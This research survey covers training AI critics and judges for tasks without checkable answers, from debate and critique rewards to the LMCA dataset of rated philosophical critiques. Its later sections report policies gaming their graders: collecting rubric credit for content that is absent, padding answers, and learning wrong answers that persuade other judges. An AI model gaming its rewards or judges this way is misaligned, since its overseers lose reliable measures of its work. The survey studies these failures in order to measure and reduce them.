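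The inserted bugs acted as a partial answer key, because a contractor could easily see whether a critique had caught them. Critics trained without them did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less often about critiques of unaltered code. Researchers could plant errors in a literature synthesis in the same way, for example by reversing the result of a trial. But planted errors only show whether a critique missed them, not whether the other problems it reports are real.

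CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who took a median of about 50 minutes per review, but it also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems. Critiques with more claims were more likely both to catch a given bug and to include a false alarm. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced reviews about as thorough as its own, with fewer false alarms.

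McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated as flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. Some of the difference arises because the 24% figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and the contractors may have accepted some objections because they sounded convincing. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy with the critic's help, so their results don't show whether catching more bugs is worth the additional false alarms.

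### Hearing both sides

Debate, proposed in 2018, lets the model being criticized reply. Two copies of a model defend rival answers and attack each other's arguments, and a judge picks the winner. In theory, this makes false objections a poor strategy, because the opponent can expose them.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested debate training on multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters, based on Llama-3-8B, could read the whole story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. A debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side, whether or not that side was correct. For comparison, the researchers trained a "consultant" to persuade the same judge with no opponent.

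Debate training made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate, while training the consultant had no clear effect on accuracy. After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story and the consultant quoted 70% fewer, though the consultant's change was barely significant. The debaters' success also carried over better than the consultant's to a judge that had not taken part in training, which suggests that the consultant had learned to exploit its own judge's weaknesses.

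Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. The judge was 77% accurate on debates and 75% accurate when it read two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. Debates with one round of speeches, in which nobody could reply, were as informative as those with two. The benefit came mainly from seeing the evidence for both answers side by side. A critic that argues to a judge unopposed is in much the same position as a single consultant. Arnesen and colleagues caution that debate had helped less on other reasoning tasks in earlier work.

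More recent results also favour comparing rival answers. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to interpret people's intentions, feelings and humour in video clips, and to respect the preferences that users express in conversation. They tried RLAC without an outside validator, using a frozen copy of the starting model to judge the critic's claims. They also tried fixed rubrics, evolving rubrics like DR Tulu's, and a method of their own. The table gives the change in each test score, in points:

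| Reward | Intentions | Feelings | Humour | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAC without outside validator | +1.50 | +2.29 | −1.15 | +10.55 |
| Fixed rubrics | +0.35 | +0.17 | +1.61 | +11.73 |
| Evolving rubrics | +1.06 | +0.33 | +1.41 | +11.40 |
| Comparing evidence | +3.23 | +6.07 | +6.35 | +30.66 |

The critic did about as well as the rubrics overall but made the model worse at recognising humour. For each pair of rival answers, the new method writes tests that would favour one over the other. For example, if the answers disagree on whether "nice job" is praise or sarcasm, one test might be whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The frozen model checks each test against the clip, and the answer with the best overall record receives the reward.

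Using many tests matters because the frozen model is an unreliable validator. In a choice between positive and negative feelings, a single test identified the right answer only 54% of the time, little better than chance, while twelve tests together did so 69% of the time. RLAC's reward depends on one claim, which is efficient when Wikipedia can be used to check it but risky when a model has to guess. However, Ong and colleagues implemented the competing methods themselves, and their tasks have short answers. Two literature reviews could differ in many ways, and writing tests that decide between them would be much harder.

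### Rewarding criticism that helps

A critique can also be judged by whether it improves the work. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing why it isn't enough to reward critiques that look good. A judge model rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but on average they helped the same writer improve its work little more than a smaller critic's did.

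In their method, a critic writes four critiques of the same text, and the writer, Qwen3-8B, revises the text once for each. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, then reads the original, the critique and the revision. It gives a high score if the critique named a real weakness, the writer acted on it, and that aspect of the text improved. GRPO trains the critic on these scores. The table shows how much one revision raised the score on WritingBench, a test of writing, before any training of the writer:

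| Feedback given to the writer | Gain |
|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | +1.01 |
| Trained critic's critique of a different text | +0.55 |
| Critique by untrained gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for good-looking critiques | +1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 |
| Critic rewarded for all three conditions | +2.78 |

Revising without a critique would have produced about a third of the best critic's gain. The rest depended on what the critique said about that particular text. The researchers then alternated between training the writer to prefer the revisions to the originals and training the critic further. On research reports, the share of reference points the writer covered rose from 71.9% to 76.1%.

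This method doesn't fully replace a validator, because gpt-oss-120B still judges whether a weakness is real. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same best critique as gpt-oss-120B for 89.5% of the prompts tested, but two models can misjudge writing in the same way. Three students compared texts for 50 writing prompts and preferred the writer trained with the new critic to the original model by 42 to 3. Kim and colleagues report no such comparison for research reports, where an invented flaw could lead the writer to remove something true.

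Where a program can check the diagnosis, training can reward accuracy separately. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), on building web pages, first trains the critic to identify which requirements a page fails, then adds a reward for critiques that lead to better pages. Even then, a long critique may contain good and bad points that share one reward. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this destabilised training with an older algorithm that had to predict the reward, and that GRPO, which compares whole critiques, worked better. RLAC largely avoids the problem by limiting the critic to one claim at a time.

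Human-written examples can also replace the validator. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes RARO, a 2025 method that trains a policy and a critic against each other and achieves strong results without a task-specific verifier. The critic learns to tell the policy's answers from human ones. This rewards answers that resemble the examples, so an answer that is better than the examples, or sound but different, may earn less reward.

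### Training the critic on checkable tasks

Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acts as its own critic on tasks without a verifiable reward. The Kimi website gives writing a research report as a typical example. Moonshot tried to keep the critic accurate by also training it on questions with known answers.

According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2 first learned to judge answers from collections of human and other preferences. During reinforcement learning, it writes several responses to a prompt and then compares them in pairs, using three sets of criteria:

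- core criteria for all responses, which cover clarity, natural conversation and objectivity
- rules against gaming, which forbid opening with praise for the user or explaining why the response is good
- criteria that people wrote for particular kinds of request

K2 can weigh these criteria against its own judgement. It ranks whole responses and doesn't have to prove that a response has a particular flaw, so it is closer to a judge than to RLAC's critic.

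K2 also trains on mathematics, programming and other tasks with verifiable rewards. Moonshot keeps updating the critic on graded rollouts from these tasks, so that its standards develop along with the policy. Moonshot hopes that a critic that learns to recognise correct work where the answer is known will also judge better where it isn't.

That may work for skills that the tasks share, such as noticing that a step doesn't follow. It is less clear how practice on mathematics would teach a critic how much weight to give a small trial. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on a leaderboard based on users' votes. But users were judging the finished model, so the ranking doesn't show what the critic contributed, or whether updating it on checkable tasks made its other judgements more accurate.

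The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* also acknowledges that the criteria may favour confident answers. They discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear answer when the user asks for a recommendation, so K2 may overstate its certainty. In fact-checking, such a critic could train the policy to give a wrong verdict when the correct one is "not enough information".

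## Judging arguments against expert ratings

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a dataset from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Its ratings could serve as a partial answer key for philosophical argument if experts who dispute a conclusion still agree on how good an objection to it is. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later project by the same team, used the ratings to train a model that scores objections.

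*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), the paper on LMCA, calls a question conceptual if it has no accessible right answer and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but debate can still make progress on it. Most questions in philosophy and many in decision theory and AI safety fit this definition.

### Rating a critique

Each entry in LMCA has a position, from one line to a long essay, and at least one critique that tries to refute it. People and language models both wrote critiques. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had collected 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques herself, and other researchers independently rated some of the same ones.

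The rubric is the same for every critique. It has seven dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1:

- centrality: how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false
- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims
- correctness: how much of what the critique says is true
- clarity: how precisely a reader can work out what it means
- dead weight: how much of the text contributes nothing (0 is best)
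- single issue: whether it sticks to one point
- overall quality

Centrality can be calculated in simple cases. Suppose that, according to a position, X and Y are independent, each is 50% likely, and either would establish Z. Z is then 75% likely. Refuting X would lower that to 50%, a reduction of one third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3.

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Raters start from this product when they choose the overall score, then adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and padding.

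As an invented example, take the position that a promise to someone who has since died is no longer binding, because breaking a promise is wrong only if it harms the person who received it, and nothing can harm the dead. Two critiques might read:

- Critique A: "Suppose you promise to keep a friend's secret and then tell it to a stranger on a train. She never finds out and is no worse off, but you have still wronged her. So breaking a promise can be wrong without doing harm."
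- Critique B: "Keeping such promises is often worthwhile. Many widows and widowers find comfort in doing what they promised."

Plausible ratings would be:

| Dimension | Critique A | Critique B |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Strength | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Centrality × strength | 0.6 | 0.045 |
| Correctness | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1.0 | 1.0 |
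| Overall | 0.6 | 0.05 |

Critique A attacks a premise the position needs, although a defender could reply that betrayal is itself a harm. Critique B is true but consistent with the position. People who disagree about whether promises to the dead are binding can still agree that A needs an answer and that B doesn't show that they are binding.

Several rules keep raters from giving credit too easily. A critique scores very low if it refutes only one of two equally plausible readings of a position. Appeals to authority add nothing to strength, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" scores 0 unless an argument comes with it. A critique also earns little for pointing out something that anyone holding the position would already know.

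Adding bad arguments to a good one usually lowers correctness but leaves centrality × strength unchanged. A reward based on the product alone would therefore encourage a policy to list as many objections as it can generate, since one of them might be sound. The overall score discourages this somewhat, because a perfect refutation surrounded by errors and waffle might get only 0.5.

### How far the experts agree

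To measure agreement, four researchers rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions, and two others rated some of them. They worked separately at first, then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed.

On a measure that combines all seven dimensions, the raters' initial scores differed from the final group average by 0.08 to 0.13, and their final scores by 0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17. The comparison favours the human raters, because their own ratings went into the average. Some of the initial disagreement wasn't philosophical, since Cooper's distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077 when she rechecked her ratings, before any discussion.

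The raters narrowed most of their large disagreements to 0.3 or less. A gap of 0.3 is still wide when the average overall score is only a little above 0.3. The most common causes of disagreement were different readings of the texts and different views on how much detail a refutation needs.

Three disagreements remained large. In one, the position was that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compared a person born without legs with a person whose government had removed their legs at birth. Its argument was that both live with the same constraint, so it would be odd to call only one of them free to walk. All four raters gave this critique a centrality of 1, but their overall scores were 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The raters disagreed about how intuitively compelling the comparison was.

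The idea behind the dataset requires that people who disagree about a critique's conclusion still agree on its strength. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* reports one critique whose raters were split on the conclusion but agreed closely on its strength. This is encouraging, but a single case is limited evidence.

An LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the benchmark's results. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge could not match them perfectly. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that the highest achievable correlation is about 0.85, which means an ideal judge would account for about 72% (0.85²) of the variation in the experts' scores.

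### How well models judge

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The remaining 40% is split equally between ACCoRD, a test of consistency, and DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. A perfect model could score 100 on each of those two, so the ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91.

On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. The index had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would approach the ceiling on LMCA in about a year. On DTBench, one model already answered 98% of the questions correctly. The overall score therefore doesn't measure how well Opus 5 judges arguments.

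The LMCA score pools critiques of all positions, so a judge can raise its score by recognising which positions are easy to refute. GRPO, however, compares only rollouts for the same prompt. The weighted pairwise ranking error is a closer match to GRPO training because it compares critiques of the same position. If the judge reverses the expert's ranking of two critiques, the error is the difference between the expert's scores. Reversing critiques that the expert scored 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of 0.02, and reversing critiques scored 0.9 and 0.1 gives an error of 0.8. If the judge ties the two critiques, the error is half the difference between the expert's scores. The metric averages the errors within each position and then across positions.

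This measure also exposes judges that keep their scores close to the average. The dataset's paper also reports results under mean squared error, where only a few of the leading models beat a constant guess of the average score. A judge that gave every critique 0.3 would do fairly well on mean squared error but be useless in training, because every rollout would get the same reward.

In tests of models from 2025 or earlier on an earlier version of LMCA, GPT-5 had a ranking error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Qwen3-8B, which is small enough for many training projects to use as a judge, was only slightly better than random at 0.164. Reasoning at length before giving a rating made little difference. The paper's best guess was that the models had learned to reason mainly on mathematics and code, and that this had not carried over to conceptual questions. If so, that counts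 against Moonshot's hope that a critic trained on checkable tasks will also judge better on other tasks. Later results for Claude Opus 4.8, described below, suggest that reasoning now helps the strongest models more.

### Why consistency is not enough

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) needs no expert ratings of arguments. Separate copies of a model give probabilities or preferences, and a program checks whether the answers are consistent. For example, the probability given for "A and B" should not exceed the probability given for A. Models generated nearly 14,000 consistency constraints of 18 types, but the index uses only the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked and approved.

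A consistency score is easy to use as a reward because a program can calculate it for any number of questions, but a model can be consistent and wrong. Suppose a model is certain that only humans can feel pain. It gives a probability of 0 to "fish feel pain" and 0 to "fish feel pain and octopuses do too", which is consistent. Another model gives 0.60 and 0.62, which is inconsistent because two claims can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Yet the second model's view of fish may be much closer to the truth.

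A violation also doesn't show which answer to change. The second model could lower 0.62 or raise 0.60 and get the same reward. Training might even favour dogmatism, since a model that always answers from one rigid theory has fewer chances to contradict itself than one that weighs several.

Cooper and colleagues use the test more modestly, treating inconsistency on a set of questions as a reason not to trust a model's reasoning about those questions. Training could similarly penalize inconsistency while rewarding good arguments.

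### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, published in August 2026, tested whether Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model with 27 billion parameters, could learn to rate critiques as the experts do.

Judges usually reason in writing before they give a rating, which is slow and gives a slightly different result each time. When *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used LMCA to compare models before and after unrelated training, most responses from the similar Qwen3.8-27B were still reasoning when they reached a limit of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). Written reasoning is also hard to train by imitation, because experts would have to write example reasoning for each critique, which takes much more work than rating it.

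The researchers therefore had the judge answer with a single digit from 0 to 9. As with confidence-based yes-or-no marks, a program reads the probability the judge gives each digit and calculates the weighted average. If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the rating is 7.1, or about 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same critique always gets the same rating, and the judge writes no reasoning.

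Without any training, Qwen did almost as well with this shortcut. In a small test, its ranking error was 0.108 with a single digit and 0.100 with written reasoning. For Opus 4.8 the errors were 0.065 and 0.050, so reasoning helped more. The comparison for Opus is rougher because Anthropic doesn't provide the model's probabilities, so the researchers had to average eight short answers instead.

Training then moved the digit probabilities towards the expert's rating. For an expert rating r, converted to the 0–9 scale, the target probability of digit d follows a bell curve around r:

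$$q(d) = \frac{e^{-(d-r)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{k=0}^{9} e^{-(k-r)^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

where σ sets the width of the curve. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the model's own probabilities p:

$$L = -\sum_{d=0}^{9} q(d) \log p(d)$$

It is smallest when p equals q. For example, if r is 4.5 and σ is 1, the target gives 35% each to 4 and 5, 13% each to 3 and 6, and almost nothing to 0 or 9.

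The bell curve prevents the model from matching a rating of 4.5 by giving 0 and 9 a probability of 50% each, as if the critique were either worthless or perfect. A loss that compared only the average digit with the expert's rating would allow this. The bell curve also penalises near misses only lightly, which makes sense when the experts are unsure of the exact number.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained a separate judge on each split. Each judge beat the untrained model on the test critiques. The judges closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both of those models reasoned in writing, and the researchers averaged three attempts from each.

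These judges went through their training data three times, which turned out to be too few. The researchers trained another judge on one of the splits for twelve passes, or epochs. The ranking errors on that split's test critiques were:

| Training | English | Mandarin translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| Three epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| Twelve epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

Training for three epochs cut the English error by 31%, and training for twelve cut it by 52%. The longer run used 262 critiques instead of 343 because the researchers set some aside for validation. With so few ratings, training probably brought out an ability the model already had, which is also how the researchers interpret the result. The twelve-epoch figure is less certain than the three-epoch one because it comes from a single split.

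### Worthless critiques that sound good

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. On one split, the researchers looked at the test critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Author of worthless critique | Number | Untrained judge's average score | Scored 0.9 or above, untrained | Scored 0.9 or above, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
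| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge's scores would be a very poor reward for a critic like RLAC's, because the critic could earn nearly full marks with a fluent objection that an expert would dismiss. A judge trained on LMCA could in principle be the validator that such a critic lacks in philosophy, with the policy's argument as the position and the critic's objection as the critique. Its rating would also distinguish serious flaws from trivial ones.

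The gap between model-written and human-written critiques suggests that the untrained judge rated critiques higher for a fluent or confident style. Another possible reason is that judge models had screened the model-written critiques before they entered LMCA, so the bad ones that got through were more likely to be those that such judges overrate. The researchers consider this effect fairly weak.

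The gains may also matter less as training goes on. Early rollouts might include many worthless critiques, which the trained judge could reject. Once a policy stopped writing those, the judge would have to tell good critiques from slightly better ones, and it improved less at that.

The researchers had the test critiques reworded to check whether the judge had merely learned to give a certain style low ratings. The trained judge still outperformed the untrained one, so it can't have relied only on the original wording. Its ratings also hardly changed when a critique was reworded.

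That stability is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the untrained judge's ratings were almost as stable. A judge can give a worthless critique the same wrong score however it is worded. Rewriting also leaves some superficial features of a critique unchanged, perhaps including the number or order of its points.

The results were less consistent on the translations. After three epochs of training, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on the Mandarin versions in two of the five splits. Too little training may partly explain this, since twelve epochs brought the Mandarin error close to the English error on the split in the table.

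The researchers had not yet trained a model against the judge when they published these results. They named this as the next step and expected reward hacking to be a major challenge. Reinforcement learning would favour whatever wording the judge overrates, whereas the rewrites in these tests changed the wording without regard to the score.

### Whose judgement the ratings record

Many researchers who study argument quality doubt that a single correct rating exists. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of 103 datasets, assumes that different ratings of the same argument can all be valid. People's backgrounds, experiences and values affect which arguments they find good, and agreement between annotators is generally only moderate. The survey recommends keeping each person's ratings instead of merging them into one.

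Only 24 of the 103 datasets include individual ratings, and researchers chose annotators to balance characteristics such as gender or political ideology in only five. Three datasets record annotators' political views. In another three, researchers excluded annotators who disagreed too often with the others, which makes agreement look higher.

The survey's findings don't apply directly to LMCA. Many of the datasets measure rhetorical effectiveness, which depends on the audience. Some of the best-known earlier datasets also used arguments of a sentence or two, rated by crowd workers on a single scale. LMCA's raters mostly judge whether a critique refutes a position, follow a long rubric, and often spend many minutes on a single rating. One would therefore expect more agreement among them.

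But the rubric doesn't remove the influence of the rater's own outlook. Raters are instructed to judge claims about what is intuitive by combining their own sense with a guess at what the average person would think. The argument about people without legs shows how much can depend on that judgment. The four people who rated all 52 test critiques also helped to create the dataset, and its paper acknowledges that other raters might have produced different results. The ceiling of 0.85 describes agreement within this small group. Philosophers from another tradition might agree with each other as closely but rate the critiques differently.

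A judge trained on LMCA therefore learns largely to predict Emery Cooper's opinion. That opinion may be very good, but a policy trained against the judge would also inherit Cooper's blind spots, and checking the judge against more of Cooper's ratings could not reveal them.

One remedy would be to predict different raters' scores separately, as the proposal for Community Notes does for different types of user. The reward could then count for less when the predicted scores diverged. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, an early release note, LMCA includes the ratings from before and after each discussion, with explanations. But it has 2,140 ratings for 1,461 critiques, so at most 679 critiques can have more than one rating. A handful of raters also can't represent the range of views on most philosophical questions.

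### Learning to take arguments apart

Training can also target a skill that comes before any rating. To reconstruct an argument is to set out its premises and conclusion, including steps that the author left unstated. The position on promises to the dead becomes:

1. Breaking a promise is wrong only if it harms the person who received it.
2. Nothing can harm the dead.
3. A promise is binding only if breaking it would be wrong (unstated).
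4. Therefore, a promise to someone who has died is not binding.

In this form, it is easy to see that critique A attacks step 1 and critique B attacks no part of the argument. People who disagree about the conclusion can agree on most of the reconstruction, although an unstated premise often leaves room for dispute.

In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) built a system that reconstructs arguments automatically and used it to create Arguinas, a training dataset. On seven critical-thinking tasks, models that had learned to reconstruct arguments did better than models that had not, and training on Arguinas gave the largest gains.

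This training teaches a model from examples, so it doesn't need a judge to score the quality of each attempt. It could also make a judge's work easier, because centrality is much clearer once the premises are listed. Experts would still need to decide whether step 1 is true.

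## How trained models game judges and rubrics

A policy can earn undeserved reward in two ways. The judge may credit an output with something it doesn't contain, or may correctly apply a rubric that omits something important. A better judge can reduce the first problem but can't fix an incomplete rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures the two problems separately in an experiment.

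### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics were model-written and came from RubricHub, a public collection. They ran each training twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, the training judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120B, a larger open model that costs more to run. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no part in training, then re-graded the outputs with the same rubrics.

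On answers from the untrained policy, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors gave undeserved credit.

The panel is a stronger reference than the training judges, but it isn't ground truth. In a separate test, human experts marked about 3,200 answer-criterion pairs in each field. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 against the experts, on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The strong judge scored about 80, similar to the panel members, and the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The two judges led to very different results in training despite these seemingly modest gaps.

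### Credit for content that isn't there

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions. To see what training was teaching it at that point, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

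$$E(t) = \frac{\sum w \, N(t) \, J(t)}{\sum w \, N(t)}$$

The sums run over all questions and criteria. N(t) is 1 if the training judge newly credits the criterion at checkpoint t, J(t) is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and w is its weight.

As an invented example, suppose the policy answers the earlier migraine question at two consecutive checkpoints, with these results:

| Criterion | Weight | Credited before | Credited now | Panel members rejecting it now |
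|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the largest trial's null result | 1.0 | no | yes | 0 |
| Separates randomised from observational evidence | 0.7 | no | yes | 3 |
| Gives sample sizes | 0.3 | no | yes | 2 |
| Does not infer causation from observational data | 0.8 | yes | yes | 3 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 2.0, and the whole panel rejects one with a weight of 0.7, so the exploitation rate is 35%. The sample-size criterion doesn't count as exploitation because one panel member accepted it. The training judge is wrong about the causal criterion, but that doesn't count either because the credit isn't new. Requiring a unanimous rejection makes the measure conservative.

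| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was for things no panel member could find in the answer. Using the strong judge reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

A rising rate doesn't by itself show that the policy games the judge more often. An unreliable judge will newly credit some criteria by mistake at every checkpoint, and once real improvement stops, these mistakes make up a larger share of the newly credited criteria. But the other measurements also indicate over-optimisation. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving, while the training reward kept rising.

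Results were similar on HealthBench, which used different rubrics and GPT-4.1 as its grader. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450.

Using a more capable policy did not prevent exploitation. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

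### How judges misread a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of undeserved credit from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three kinds of error were about equally common. The examples in the table are invented:

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion accepted as the whole | 36.0% | Says that the claim was true in 2015 but is false now | Only that the claim is false now |
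| Implied content taken as stated | 34.6% | States that the studies cannot establish causation | A remark that the studies were observational |
| Related topic taken as the claim | 29.4% | States that the trial found no reduction in migraines | A description of how the trial counted migraines |

The judges already had instructions to withhold credit unless the answer met every part of a criterion, but this didn't prevent the error. The weak judge gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that grading with rubrics has limits that aren't specific to one model. The classification may also have made the proportions look more similar than they were, since the same two models described and classified every case.

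Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 rollouts in which a judge had given credit for a particular criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%. Removing the required content therefore reduced credit more than removing general statements did, but both judges still gave credit in most cases.

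Fan and Yoon call this "vacuous credit". In one of their cases, a patient with a new stent asks how often to see a doctor and whether the advice depends on the country or area. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer notes only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

One such mistake can reverse the direction of a training update. In the original migraine example, answer B didn't mention the largest trial and had a reward of 0.357 and an advantage of −0.82. If the judge wrongly gave it credit for reporting the trial's result, its reward would rise to 0.714 and its advantage to +0.28. GRPO would then increase the probability of an answer that omits the most important evidence.

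These results show why a judge's error rate on ordinary outputs poorly predicts its reliability in training. GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit on only about 10% of all medical criteria when the policy was untrained. Training then reinforces the outputs that receive undeserved credit.

### Errors that other judges share

A reference panel can expose undeserved credit only if its members don't make the same mistake. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied this with school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. Qwen3-4B wrote solutions, judged them without seeing the correct answers, and trained on its own verdicts. Zhou used the answer key only to measure the result.

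The model had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. Over two rounds of training, the share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy did not improve. In a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy did not widen.

The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges not used in training. One round of training raised the share of wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B accepted from 48% to 57%. The share rose from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 57% to 77% for the larger Qwen3-14B. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all had to agree, they accepted 55%, up from 44%. The wrong answers that fooled the judge became shorter and were cleanly laid out, so surface tricks don't explain the change.

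If a is the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, the judge overstates accuracy by

$$(1 - a)f - am$$

The judge can't overstate a policy's accuracy, a, by more than 1 − a, so there is little room for inflation when the policy is usually right. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84% and the judge overstated it by only 9 points. Zhou also tried TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which the policy was already right 89% of the time, and found no inflation.

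In fact-checking, the danger is therefore greatest for claims that models usually get wrong, such as those with conflicting evidence. A trained checker may learn to argue persuasively for the wrong verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel uses much stronger models than Zhou's, but it may still share some errors with the training judges, and the exploitation rate would not count those.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

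To distinguish the effects of incomplete rubrics from those of judge errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the model trained on medical questions with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it.

The panel members also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

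| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. If judge error explains the difference, it caused more than half of the weak judge's decline in medicine and most of it in science. The rubric can't account for all of the rest, because the strong judge also made mistakes.

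### What rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues begin their explanation with the kinds of criteria in the rubrics. A response meets a presence-based criterion by including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and an absence-based criterion by avoiding something, such as a false claim. A language model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence-based criteria (the last two rows of the table) carried 8.6%, and criteria that fitted neither group carried the rest.

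| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
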